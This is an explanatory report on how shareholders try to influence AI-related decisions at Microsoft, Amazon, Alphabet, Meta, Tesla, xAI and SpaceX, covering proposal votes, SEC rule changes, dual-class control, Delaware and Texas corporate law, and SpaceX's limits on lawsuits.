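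Investors are also wary of telling a board how to organize itself. The proposals for an advisory council at Amazon and for AI oversight by Alphabet's audit committee were among the least popular of 2026. Glass Lewis concludes that investors won't override a board unless the sponsor identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. That fits the results, though Glass Lewis advises many of the voters whose reasoning it describes.

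### What the votes are for

Boards usually reply that a new report would duplicate existing work. In 2024 Meta's board said the company's existing efforts made a report on AI misinformation unnecessary, and Alphabet's board cited the company's risk frameworks and product policies. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta said in 2026 that they already published relevant climate information. Microsoft's board opposed all six outside proposals in December 2025, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders invoke Orwell and Copilot as execs tout generational moment*.

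The boards' reply often does not address what the sponsors want. A company can describe its safeguards at length without showing whether they work. The misinformation proposal at Meta asked how the company would measure how effective its efforts were. Michael Connor of Open MIC, a group that backed the 2023 proposal at Microsoft, said the company "needs to show its work" (quoted in Open MIC, *Shareholders Demand Transparency from Microsoft on Material Risks of AI-Powered Disinformation*, 2023). The boards' reply is more convincing against proposals for new committees and councils, since directors are responsible for organizing their own oversight.

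Many sponsors don't expect their resolutions to pass. Kelly Poole of As You Sow, a nonprofit behind the climate proposals, told Insurance Journal that such proposals let investors signal concern and educate others, and that the exact percentage of votes in favor matters less. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that drawing other investors' attention to a risk could affect the share price. A vote might therefore put pressure on a company even if the board ignores the result.

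A weak result is also a signal, which is a problem for the signaling argument. When Amazon's shareholders voted on the climate proposal in 2026, the company pointed out that support was lower than the year before. It is also hard to say what result would count as failure if the percentage hardly matters. Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that used similar methods to enforce companies' climate promises, gave up in May 2026 after concluding that these methods worked only "at the margins."

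### What companies changed

Microsoft offers the clearest example of a large majority vote leading a company to act. In 2021 Arjuna Capital asked the company to assess its policies on workplace sexual harassment, and the proposal won 78% of the vote, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Touts $39.8B in Returns During Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2021). Microsoft then commissioned and released a report on those policies, which GeekWire's *Nirvana's Krist Novoselic and other Microsoft shareholders press company on AI safety* credits to the proposal. The board could not have ignored that vote without defying most of its shareholders, but it faced no such problem with Arjuna's AI proposals, which won 21% and 19%.

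A shareholder proposal can also get results without a vote. In August 2022 the Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace asked Microsoft to report on whether its lobbying matched its principles on issues including AI. The sisters withdrew the proposal that November in exchange for Microsoft's promise to improve its disclosures on political engagement, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022). This exchange is strong evidence that the proposal led to the promise, but Microsoft did not commit to changing how it lobbies on AI.

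The evidence is much weaker in the case that has received the most attention, the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. On July 1, 2025, 59 shareholders with more than $80 million in stock asked the company to assess how well it detects customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. On September 25, *The Guardian* reported that Microsoft had restricted the military's use of some of its technology. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* (2025), a document supporting the proposal, gives both dates but describes the restrictions as a response to journalists' findings of mass surveillance of Palestinians.

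Media reports explain the timing of Microsoft's restrictions better than the shareholder filing does. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), which also supports the proposal, says that the company's initial review found no misuse and that Microsoft did a second one only after media reports. Employees had raised the same concerns since 2024, and Microsoft fired four who took part in protests in 2025. The shareholders may have added to the pressure, but the media reports and employee protests could explain the restrictions on their own.

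The shareholders have a somewhat better claim to credit for what happened after the December 2025 vote, when the proposal got 26.3%. In June 2026 Microsoft published a summary of its second review and announced stricter human rights checks for its work with national security agencies, according to *Microsoft verschärft Menschenrechtskontrollen nach Militär-Skandal* (2026). The board had a reason to act, since a quarter of the votes had just gone against it and it could expect the proposal to return. But Microsoft had promised to share the review's findings, and the press coverage was a separate reason to tighten its checks. No one at Microsoft has credited the shareholders the way Alphabet's lawyer credited the pension funds' lawsuit with producing a new committee.

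The sponsors said the summary left out the investigation's methods and didn't address whether the military had used surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza. They filed again, this time with more than $300 million in stock. Their request is Proposal 5 at Microsoft's annual meeting on December 8, 2026.

### The SEC's retreat

On November 17, 2025, the SEC's staff announced that they would stop answering almost all requests from companies to exclude shareholder proposals until the end of September 2026. They cited the long government shutdown and a large volume of other filings, according to *Shareholder Proposals* (2025). They would still answer requests about proposals that state law doesn't let shareholders make. For other proposals, the staff would send a letter of no objection if the company declared that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, but they wouldn't check that basis.

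In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals from its ballot. SEC staff agreed in five cases, sponsors withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon moved to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. At the previous year's rate, two or three would have. The comparison supports Glass Lewis's view that the lack of staff review had a significant effect, although the staff might have found the 2026 proposals easier to exclude. It is also unclear how many of the seven were about AI.

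Companies filed over 100 fewer notices to exclude proposals than the year before, and shareholders filed about 20% fewer proposals, according to Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*. But companies disproportionately excluded new and revised proposals, which is bad for campaigns on a subject as new as AI.

A shareholder can sue a company for excluding a proposal. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five such lawsuits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. New York City's employee pension fund sued AT&T over a proposal on workforce diversity data, and the case settled. The SEC's review had cost sponsors little, but a large pension fund can pay for a lawsuit much more easily than a small religious order can.

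On August 14, 2026, the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) ended all staff replies to companies that give notice they are excluding a shareholder proposal. Companies must still give the notice.

A month later, on September 16, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. State law and each company's own governing documents would then decide whether shareholders' proposals appear in the proxy statement. Some states are already less friendly to sponsors. Texas, for example, lets companies require sponsors to hold many more shares. The SEC argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has held back the development of state law. A related change would give companies more freedom to vote shareholders' proxies on proposals left out of the proxy statement, unless those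 shareholders opt out.

The public had 60 days to comment after the proposal appeared in the Federal Register. In early December 2026, the proposal was still pending and Rule 14a-8 remained in force.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has called the current system the "tyranny of the minority." He said that one person was responsible for about 41% of the proposals that went to a vote in the 2025–2026 season, and that only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. The figures show that one determined filer can take up a lot of companies' time. But Atkins's description of sponsors as "fringe interests" doesn't fit an AI proposal at Apple that won more than a third of the vote with the support of two of the company's ten largest shareholders. Investors who petitioned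 the SEC to keep the rule argued that scattered owners have few other ways to hold managers to account, ESG Dive reports.

The National Legal and Policy Center submitted proposals asking Procter & Gamble, Microsoft and Oracle to preserve shareholders' access to the ballot. Microsoft settled (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*) and agreed to preserve proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The group got this commitment without winning a vote. If the SEC abolishes the rule, shareholders who want Microsoft to extend the commitment may have to negotiate without a federal right to put the question on the ballot.

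## Meta: one controlling shareholder and the courts

Outside shareholders have gained more from Meta through lawsuits than through shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg founded the company, which was called Facebook until 2021, and is its chief executive and chairman. On April 1, 2026 he held 60.8% of the votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). That gives him a majority on his own, whereas Alphabet's two founders have to combine their votes to reach one. Nearly all of Zuckerberg's votes came from his 341.8 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and make up 13.5% of Meta's stock.

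As a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, Meta could fill most of its board with insiders, but it has chosen not to. The board counts every director except Zuckerberg as independent, although several run companies that do business with Meta, and he can vote any director out at the next annual meeting.

Outside shareholders wouldn't control the board right away even if Zuckerberg lost his majority. Once Class B shares carry less than half of the votes, Meta's charter automatically gives directors staggered three-year terms, with a third of the seats up for election each year. Only the board could then fill vacancies. Outside shareholders would have to win elections at two annual meetings in a row to replace most of the directors.

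### Who decided on the AI spending

Meta's capital spending, mostly on data centers and computing equipment, was about $72 billion in 2025. In October 2026 the company forecast $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Its revenue in 2025 was $201 billion.

Managers proposed this spending and the board oversaw it. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, told shareholders that the board had followed the AI strategy closely, including "key strategic and financial transactions." In June 2025 the board set up a risk and strategy committee of independent directors, which met twice that year. Meta doesn't publish its board minutes, so outsiders can't tell whether the directors ever rejected or scaled back a plan.

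At Meta's annual meeting on May 27, 2026, shareholders elected directors, approved the auditor and voted on ten shareholder proposals, none of which would have approved or limited the AI budget. The closest was a proposal for equal voting from NorthStar, which also sponsored a similar one at Alphabet. The Meta proposal cited a fall in the company's share price in October 2025 that erased $214 billion of market value after investors were alarmed by the AI spending.

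The share price was therefore the only outside check on the spending, and a weak one. Meta roughly doubled its capital spending in the year after that fall. When it reported results in October 2026, its shares first rose by as much as 7%, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). By the next morning they were down 3% because of the higher spending outlook, Moadel (2026) reported in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*.

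A much bigger fall in Meta's share price may once have led Zuckerberg to cut spending. In 2022 the shares lost about 70% of their value by early November, partly because investors disliked the company's spending on virtual reality. Zuckerberg then laid off 11,000 people and lowered planned investment for the next year. But Meta's advertising revenue was also shrinking, so he might have made cuts anyway.

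Investors could gain more leverage if Meta needs their money. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $2.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Meta's forecasts imply that it must raise hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Rijo (*Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, 2026). Investors who dislike Meta's plans can refuse to buy new shares or pay less for them.

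### What outside shareholders voted for in 2026

All ten shareholder proposals failed. The official support column below counts only votes for and against. The next column removes Zuckerberg's votes, as corpgov did in *Meta AGM Results*. The last column uses the counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) to show votes in favor as a share of all votes Zuckerberg doesn't control, including votes not cast.

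| Proposal | Official support | Without Zuckerberg | Share of all outside votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% | 61% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% | 60% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% | 45% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% | 23% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% | 15% |

These estimates are firmer than those for Alphabet because one person holds 99.8% of Class B and almost all of that class was present at the meeting. Zuckerberg also clearly voted against equal voting, because the 3,648 million votes against it exceed the total of about 1,545 million that Class A holders cast on the question.

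So most outside shareholders wanted equal voting, even if everyone who did not vote is counted as opposed. They also wanted Meta to hold its advisory vote on executive pay every year instead of every three years. The board replied that shareholders had chosen the three-year schedule in 2025. That argument is circular, because Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes on that question too.

The Illinois state treasurer and a fund run by the asset manager Schroders submitted the proposal to publish results by class. The board answered that Meta's ownership figures already let shareholders interpret the results. ICCR (2026), in a document supporting the proposal, objected that these aren't the same as results by class. The board's answer has some merit in Meta's case, since anyone can subtract a single holder's votes. Directors would still find official figures harder to dismiss than an outsider's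 estimate, and Meta has not identified any real burden in publishing them.

Outside shareholders supported Zuckerberg himself, casting 79.4% of their votes to keep him on the board. John Elkann, another director, got only 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes. Elkann had missed more than a quarter of his meetings in 2025, which Meta attributed to unavoidable conflicts. He would probably have kept his seat anyway because nobody ran against him. As at Alphabet, the AI proposals would have lost even without the founder's votes.

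### A plan for non-voting shares, dropped and revived

In April 2016 Facebook proposed a new class of non-voting stock. Every shareholder would get two new shares for each share they owned. Zuckerberg had promised to give away 99% of his shares during his lifetime, and the plan would have let him give away or sell the non-voting ones while keeping control. Shareholders approved it that June, with Zuckerberg casting a majority of the votes.

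Shareholders sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases without a jury. They argued that lasting control with a much smaller stake was valuable and that Zuckerberg was paying nothing for it. A committee of three directors had negotiated with him on the other shareholders' behalf. Court filings showed that one of them, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had texted Zuckerberg during the talks, coaching him on how to win over the other two.

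Facebook dropped the plan on September 22, 2017, four days before the trial, at which Zuckerberg was due to testify. He said the share price had risen so much that he could fund his philanthropy and keep control for at least 20 years without the new class of shares. That may be true, but the price had been rising for months, so the timing suggests that the lawsuit was the main reason he gave up the plan when he did.

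The shareholders stopped the plan but got no lasting protection against another one. On October 20, 2026, seven entities that hold stock for Zuckerberg gave written approval for a new class of non-voting stock, Class C. They had 56.1% of the votes, so Meta didn't need a shareholder meeting, as it explained to the other shareholders in its *Information Statement* (2026). From January 19, 2027, each shareholder is to get one Class C share for every share they own.

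Meta can then sell Class C shares to raise money, or pay staff with them, without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power. He can also sell his own, though an agreement with Meta restricts his sales. If he sold all the Class C shares from this first distribution, he would have about 61% of the votes with less than 7% of the stock. He and the other shareholders will get more Class C shares if the stock price reaches very high targets.

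One of Zuckerberg's reasons was a wealth tax proposed in California, which could cost him $12 billion, according to Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*. The tax alone didn't threaten his control. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, reported that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling shares before he lost his majority. That implies a price of around $580 a share. The deal lets him sell about $23.8 billion of stock at once. If he had sold that much Class B stock instead, he would still have had about 57% of the votes, but Meta could have raised only about $440 billion in voting stock before he lost his majority. The new class lets him sell stock and keep control while Meta funds AI with new shares.

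*Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) describes a complaint filed on October 27 by two pension and benefit funds for steamfitters and two individual investors. According to the complaint, Zuckerberg first asked for 20 new shares for each existing one, plus a pay package, and a committee of three directors called this "excessive." The plaintiffs say he then "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any new voting shares for Meta's plans and to leave California. They call the threat to leave empty because the tax would apply to anyone who lived in the state on January 1, 2026.

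The outcome will probably depend on the committee. Meta didn't ask outside shareholders to approve the deal, so under Delaware's amended law its best defense is that informed, disinterested directors approved it. In Meta's favor, the committee got Zuckerberg down from 20 shares to one and limited his sales. But the plaintiffs say the committee's members weren't independent of him, and point out that one of them, Tony Xu, gave at least $2 million to a campaign against the tax.

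A recent ruling should encourage the plaintiffs. In October 2026 the same court blocked a plan to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the court found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove a special committee had acted to appease the founders. The court later allowed Cloudflare to seek an immediate review of that order, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*.

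Meta wanted a full trial before January 19. The court instead scheduled a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan temporarily, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. Scott (2026) reported on November 19 in *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta (NASDAQ* that a trial in April would settle whether the plan can go ahead. The new shares will exist before that trial unless the court blocks the plan in the meantime or Meta postpones it.

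### Harm outside the company: *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*

Both suits over non-voting shares accused Zuckerberg of taking something from Meta's other shareholders. James McRitchie, a longtime campaigner for shareholder rights, made a much broader claim in a 2022 suit. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that wants investors to protect the whole economy, supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

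McRitchie argued that because directors owe their duties to shareholders, they must take into account the losses a company's conduct causes to its shareholders' other investments. Most investors own shares in many companies, so their returns depend mostly on how the whole economy does. If a company raises its own profits by doing things that harm other people more than they benefit the company, its diversified shareholders lose more on their other investments than they make on that company.

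Suppose an AI product adds $1 billion to Meta's value but reduces the value of other companies by $3 billion. A fund that owns 1% of every company gains $10 million on Meta and loses $30 million on the rest. Zuckerberg, whose wealth is mostly in Meta, gains about $135 million and loses little. McRitchie argued that this difference gave Zuckerberg and other directors a conflict of interest. If the court had agreed, the directors would have had to prove their decisions were fair instead of receiving the court's usual deference.

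Laster dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* on April 30, 2024, before trial. He accepted that directors owe duties to stockholders, but held that they owe them to stockholders as investors in that particular company (Laster, 2024). Directors must therefore try to make their own company more valuable, even if this leaves many of its owners worse off overall. He based this on more than 200 years of court rulings, according to Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*. He wrote that McRitchie "has not made a persuasive case for change" (Dayton Daily News).

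There is also a practical case for Laster's rule. Shareholders own different portfolios, so directors who had to protect all those portfolios would need to guess what each shareholder owns and how a product would affect thousands of other companies. They could also defend almost any decision by pointing to a benefit somewhere in the economy. But the rule leaves diversified investors without a legal remedy for what may be a large loss.

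An investor who fears that Meta's AI will cause harm outside the company, such as fraud or cyberattacks on other companies, therefore can't sue its directors just for ignoring that harm. The directors may still consider it, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) stresses, especially if it could hurt Meta through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Laster also noted that companies can adopt different arrangements by private agreement, according to Midpage's *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. Meta could, for example, become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects. But that would require a charter change, which Zuckerberg can block.

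### The privacy settlement

Harm to outsiders can support a lawsuit if the company broke the law in causing it. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Facebook was already under a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to protect users' privacy. It paid a $5 billion fine in 2019.

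Shareholders brought a derivative suit against Zuckerberg, other directors and former executives. They first used their inspection rights, and in 2019 a judge ordered Facebook to hand over internal records about privacy. They accused the directors of knowingly letting the company violate the FTC's order. They also claimed that the board had overpaid the FTC to keep Zuckerberg from being held personally responsible. If true, that would have been unfair dealing as well as failed oversight. They wanted the defendants to repay Meta about $8 billion for the fine and other costs.

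The trial began on July 16, 2025, and the two sides settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. The terms became public in November. The settlement was for $190 million, the second-largest ever in a derivative suit over failed oversight, according to NorthStar's proposal. That was about 2% of what the plaintiffs sought and less than Meta's operating income for an average day in 2025. The case ended without a ruling on whether the directors had done anything wrong.

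The threat of such a suit may still make directors take the law more seriously, since a court can order them to pay personally if they acted in bad faith. Meta keeps incurring costs that could lead to similar claims. An $18 billion settlement with nearly all US states reduced its profit in the third quarter of 2026, The Straits Times reported. To win a suit, even after a large penalty, shareholders would have to show that directors made no good-faith effort to monitor compliance, or knew of violations and ignored them.

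### Why the AI budget is out of reach

The business judgment rule would almost certainly defeat a suit over the size of Meta's AI budget. Unlike the non-voting shares, the spending doesn't obviously give Zuckerberg anything at other shareholders' expense, and he loses more than anyone else if it goes badly. A claim of failed oversight doesn't fit, because building data centers isn't illegal. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit that blamed Citigroup's directors for huge losses on subprime mortgages. It held that directors don't breach their duty to oversee the company by misjudging a business risk.

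Shareholders could sue over particular parts of the AI program, such as an overpriced deal with Zuckerberg or training on data that the directors knew was illegally obtained. But they could challenge only the deal or the lawbreaking, so Meta could keep spending just as much on AI.

### Still in Delaware

In early 2025, Meta discussed moving its legal home from Delaware, whose courts hear these suits, to Texas or another state, according to Reuters' *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware* (2025). A spokesperson declined to comment. Bloomberg's *Meta discusses reincorporating its business outside Delaware* (2025) confirmed the talks through its own source.

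Meta has not left Delaware. In October 2026 it announced that it would file its new charter there, and it has announced no plan to reincorporate elsewhere. If the board proposed a move, Zuckerberg could give shareholder approval by himself, as he did for the Class C shares.

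## Tesla, xAI and SpaceX: deals between companies under one controller

Elon Musk has arranged deals between companies he runs, each with its own outside shareholders, whereas Zuckerberg's plan for non-voting stock was a deal between him and his own company. Musk's AI developer xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, bought the social network X in 2025 and sold stock to the carmaker Tesla in January 2026. Weeks later, the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI. SpaceX went public in June on terms that make it very hard for shareholders to sue over deals of this kind.

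Musk is chief executive of both Tesla and SpaceX. He has more than four-fifths of the votes at SpaceX, but he owns about 20% of Tesla, which has one vote per share.

When one company buys another with its own stock, the values put on the two companies decide how much of the combined business each group of shareholders gets. Suppose a deal shifts an amount T from the shareholders of company A to those of company B, because it values B too highly. A person who owns a fraction p of A and q of B gains

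(q − p)T

So the controller is neutral about the price only if they own the same fraction of both companies. Otherwise they gain when the deal overvalues the company in which they own the larger fraction.

### Founding xAI outside Tesla

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July, according to FinTech Weekly's *xAI Buys X*. Tesla was already developing AI for self-driving cars and humanoid robots. Tesla's shareholders had no vote on whether Musk, its chief executive, could start his own AI company, and Tesla got no stake in it. In January 2024 Musk wrote that he would rather build AI and robotics products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes.

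A Cleveland pension fund for bakers and Teamsters and two individual investors brought a derivative suit in Delaware on June 13, 2024. They accused Musk of taking a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla, hiring away its AI staff and sending its reserved Nvidia chips to xAI and X. They also accused the directors of letting him. They wanted the court to make Musk hand his xAI stake to Tesla.

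Musk responded to some of this by saying that Tesla had nowhere to put the chips at the time, and that one engineer who moved to xAI would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Neither answer addresses the main complaint, that Tesla's directors never got to decide whether Tesla should build what xAI built. The suit was still pending when Tesla invested in xAI in January 2026.

### The merger with X

On March 28, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had bought X, formerly Twitter, with xAI stock. *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, and that neither company had to publish its finances. According to Fidelity's *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, an xAI investor said Musk told investors about the deal but didn't ask for their approval.

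At those values, xAI's existing shareholders kept 80/113, or 70.8%, of the combined company. If X was worth only $20 billion, their share of the $100 billion total was worth $70.8 billion, so they lost $9.2 billion to X's owners. There is some reason to doubt the price of X. Including debt, it was $45 billion, $1 billion more than the 2022 buyout of Twitter, and the analyst Gil Luria said this was no coincidence. If Luria is right, Musk chose a price that spared X's investors a loss on paper.

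Many investors had little reason to dispute the price because they owned stock in both xAI and X. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, whose companies were the second-largest investors in both, welcomed the deal. An investor who owned only xAI stock could have sued, but would first have needed to find out what X was worth.

### Tesla's vote and its investment

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders held an advisory vote on a shareholder's proposal that the board authorize an investment in xAI. The board made no recommendation. About 1,059 million votes were for the proposal and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. The proposal received 53.6% of the votes for and against, but it failed because abstentions count under Tesla's bylaws, which reduced its support to 43.3%.

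The totals don't show how Musk voted. He held more than 400 million shares and had said publicly that he would like Tesla to invest. If he voted 400 million shares in favor, other shareholders voted against the investment by 916 million votes to 659 million.

Tesla's board acted on the proposal even though it had lost. In January 2026 the company revealed that it had put $2 billion into xAI's preferred stock as part of a $20 billion funding round, Fortune (2026) reported. The board was within its rights, and its chief executive wanted the investment. Boards at Alphabet and Meta, by contrast, turned down proposals that most of their outside shareholders supported.

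The price of Tesla's investment in xAI is easier to defend than the process behind it. Tesla said it invested on the same terms as the other investors in the round, who had no obvious reason to overpay. After SpaceX bought xAI, Tesla held 19.0 million SpaceX shares, which had cost it about $105 each. At SpaceX's offering price of $135, they were worth $2.56 billion, so Tesla's shareholders would have trouble showing that the investment lost them money.

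### The merger into SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and investors got 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). In its later accounts, SpaceX treats the two as companies "under common control," meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller.

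Each board set the value of its own company. To Vima, citing investor documents, reported that Morgan Stanley didn't provide a fairness opinion, a banker's formal statement that a price is reasonable. Such opinions are less common in deals between private companies, and companies have to pay for them, so the lack of one doesn't by itself show that the price was unfair. But no public market price supported the two round valuations, and one estimate put xAI's value as high as $294 billion.

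Much more money was at stake than in the X deal. SpaceX's shareholders got 80% of the combined company. They lost $80 billion to xAI's investors if xAI was worth $150 billion instead of $250 billion, and gained about $35 billion if it was worth $294 billion.

Investors in both companies soon had large paper gains. The combined company was worth $1.25 trillion in February and about $1.69 trillion in June, before counting the new money from its stock offering. These gains probably help explain why few investors complained, but they aren't evidence that the split was fair. SpaceX's original investors might have gained more if they had given up less than 20%.

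The merger also brought SpaceX other related-party deals. Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, runs the investment firm Valor, which leases computing equipment to xAI. xAI must pay about $20.2 billion over the terms of the three leases, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing. xAI also bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025. SpaceX planned to have its audit committee review such deals after the listing, and members with a stake in a deal would not vote on it.

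### How Delaware and Texas changed the rules

A Tesla shareholder who owned nine shares brought a derivative suit over Musk's 2018 pay package, and in January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery canceled the package, then worth about $56 billion. The court found that Musk had controlled Tesla for purposes of the pay deal, although he owned only 21.9% of the company. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas the next month, and Tesla followed in June. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025.

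Delaware responded to the threat of more departures by passing Senate Bill 21 in March 2025, an amendment that made controllers' deals easier to defend. Before then, courts generally deferred to directors on such a deal only if both an independent committee and the disinterested shareholders had approved it. Musk's stake in Tesla is below the one-third of votes that the amendment generally requires for a shareholder to count as controlling.

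The amendment doesn't cover lawsuits pending on February 17, 2025, so the Tesla shareholders who sued over xAI in 2024 can still use the older, stricter law.

Texas went further in May 2025 with Senate Bill 29, which lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its stock, for bringing a derivative suit. Courts must also presume that directors and officers acted in good faith and in the company's interests. To win, a shareholder must overcome that presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. An unfair price is therefore not enough by itself, even if an executive was on both sides of the deal.

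The company can also ask a court to rule at the start of a deal that the members of its special committee are independent. Shareholders who want to dispute that later need new facts. This gives directors certainty, but the court has to decide before anyone has seen how the committee behaves. At Facebook, Andreessen's texts to Zuckerberg became known only through a lawsuit over what the committee had done.

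Tesla adopted the 3% threshold the same month the law passed. Fortune (2026) put Tesla's value at roughly $1.6 trillion in June 2026, so a shareholder would need about $48 billion of stock to sue over its $2 billion investment in xAI. Shareholders can combine their stakes to reach 3%. A few giant fund managers each own that much, but they rarely sue.

### SpaceX's shares

SpaceX sold 555.6 million Class A shares at $135 each and began trading on June 12, 2026. The table uses the same share counts as the prospectus's main estimate of Musk's voting power.

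| Class | Votes per share | Shares (millions) | Share of all stock | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7,380 | 56.4% | 11.5% |
| B | 10 | 5,696 | 43.6% | 88.5% |
| C | 0 | None issued | 0% | 0% |

Musk had 82.4% of the votes after the offering, or 84.4% counting stock options he could exercise soon. His economic interest is less clear because the roughly 46% of shares he held included 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can vote now but will keep only if he meets performance and other conditions. He owned about 40% of the remaining shares. The new investors paid $75 billion for 4.2% of the stock and 0.9% of the votes.

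Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which means five on a board of eight. They keep that right as long as any Class B share exists. All shareholders vote on the remaining seats, but Musk has a majority of those votes too. Only a majority of Class B votes can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive, so nobody can remove him without his own votes.

These rules protect Musk even if he sells most of his stock. As at Alphabet, selling a Class B share usually turns it into Class A, so fewer Class B shares remain. If the other Class B holders kept theirs, he could own less than 4% of the company and still have a majority of Class B. He could then choose most of the directors and block his own removal, although he would have lost his majority of all votes. Page and Brin have no such protection at Alphabet and would lose control of board elections much sooner.

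SpaceX's outside shareholders also lack two protections that many minority shareholders have. The company's charter removes most of the separate class votes that Texas law would otherwise give them on changes to their shares. Musk may also take business opportunities to his other companies, or compete with SpaceX directly, without breaching a duty to it. A SpaceX shareholder would therefore find it very hard to bring a suit like the one Tesla shareholders brought over xAI.

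### What it takes to sue or file a proposal

SpaceX adopted the full 3% threshold for derivative suits. Based on about 13.1 billion shares, a shareholder needs 392 million to bring one. That stake was worth $53 billion at the offering price and $63 billion at the first day's closing price of $160.95 (Space Foundation, 2026).

Of the directors and large holders listed in the prospectus, only Musk and Gracias's Valor funds held that much. Tesla held $2.56 billion of SpaceX stock at the offering price, less than a twentieth of what it would need. A federal court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company, as SpaceX told investors, but other courts could disagree.

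Shareholder proposals face comparable limits. According to the prospectus's risk section, a sponsor must have held at least 3% of the voting shares for at least six months, although another passage repeats the state law's alternative of $1 million of stock. Sponsors must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold only 17.6% of the votes, so any sponsor would have to solicit Musk to meet this requirement.

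SpaceX's limits on other lawsuits are more complicated than the usual description of compulsory arbitration. Fortune (2026) reported that all shareholder claims must go to arbitration, a private process in which hired arbitrators decide the case. In fact, SpaceX's bylaws send disputes to these places, in order:

1. Shareholders must first use the Texas Business Court's division in Houston.
2. If another court makes a final decision not to transfer a case there, the dispute goes to arbitration in Houston.
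3. If a court rules that the arbitration clause can't be enforced, the case goes to the federal court in Houston.
4. If that court has no authority over the case, it goes to the state courts of Harris County.

The bylaws ban jury trials and class actions at every stage. In a class action, one investor sues on behalf of everyone with the same claim. Suppose a misleading statement costs a million small investors $300 each. Together they lose $300 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $300. A large pension fund might still sue over its own losses, so the ban on class actions mostly protects the company from claims by small investors.

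Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes SpaceX's arbitration rules as a close copy of federal securities litigation without the class action. SpaceX kept many of the usual legal standards, and a court can review an award for legal errors. Such review is unusual, since arbitration awards are normally hard to appeal, and it protects the company as much as investors from a freak decision.

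Thousands of separate arbitration claims could still cost SpaceX a lot, so when more than three arise from similar conduct within three years, its bylaws pause all but the first. The shareholders in those cases must also share the arbitration fees, though SpaceX refunds anyone who wins on every claim.

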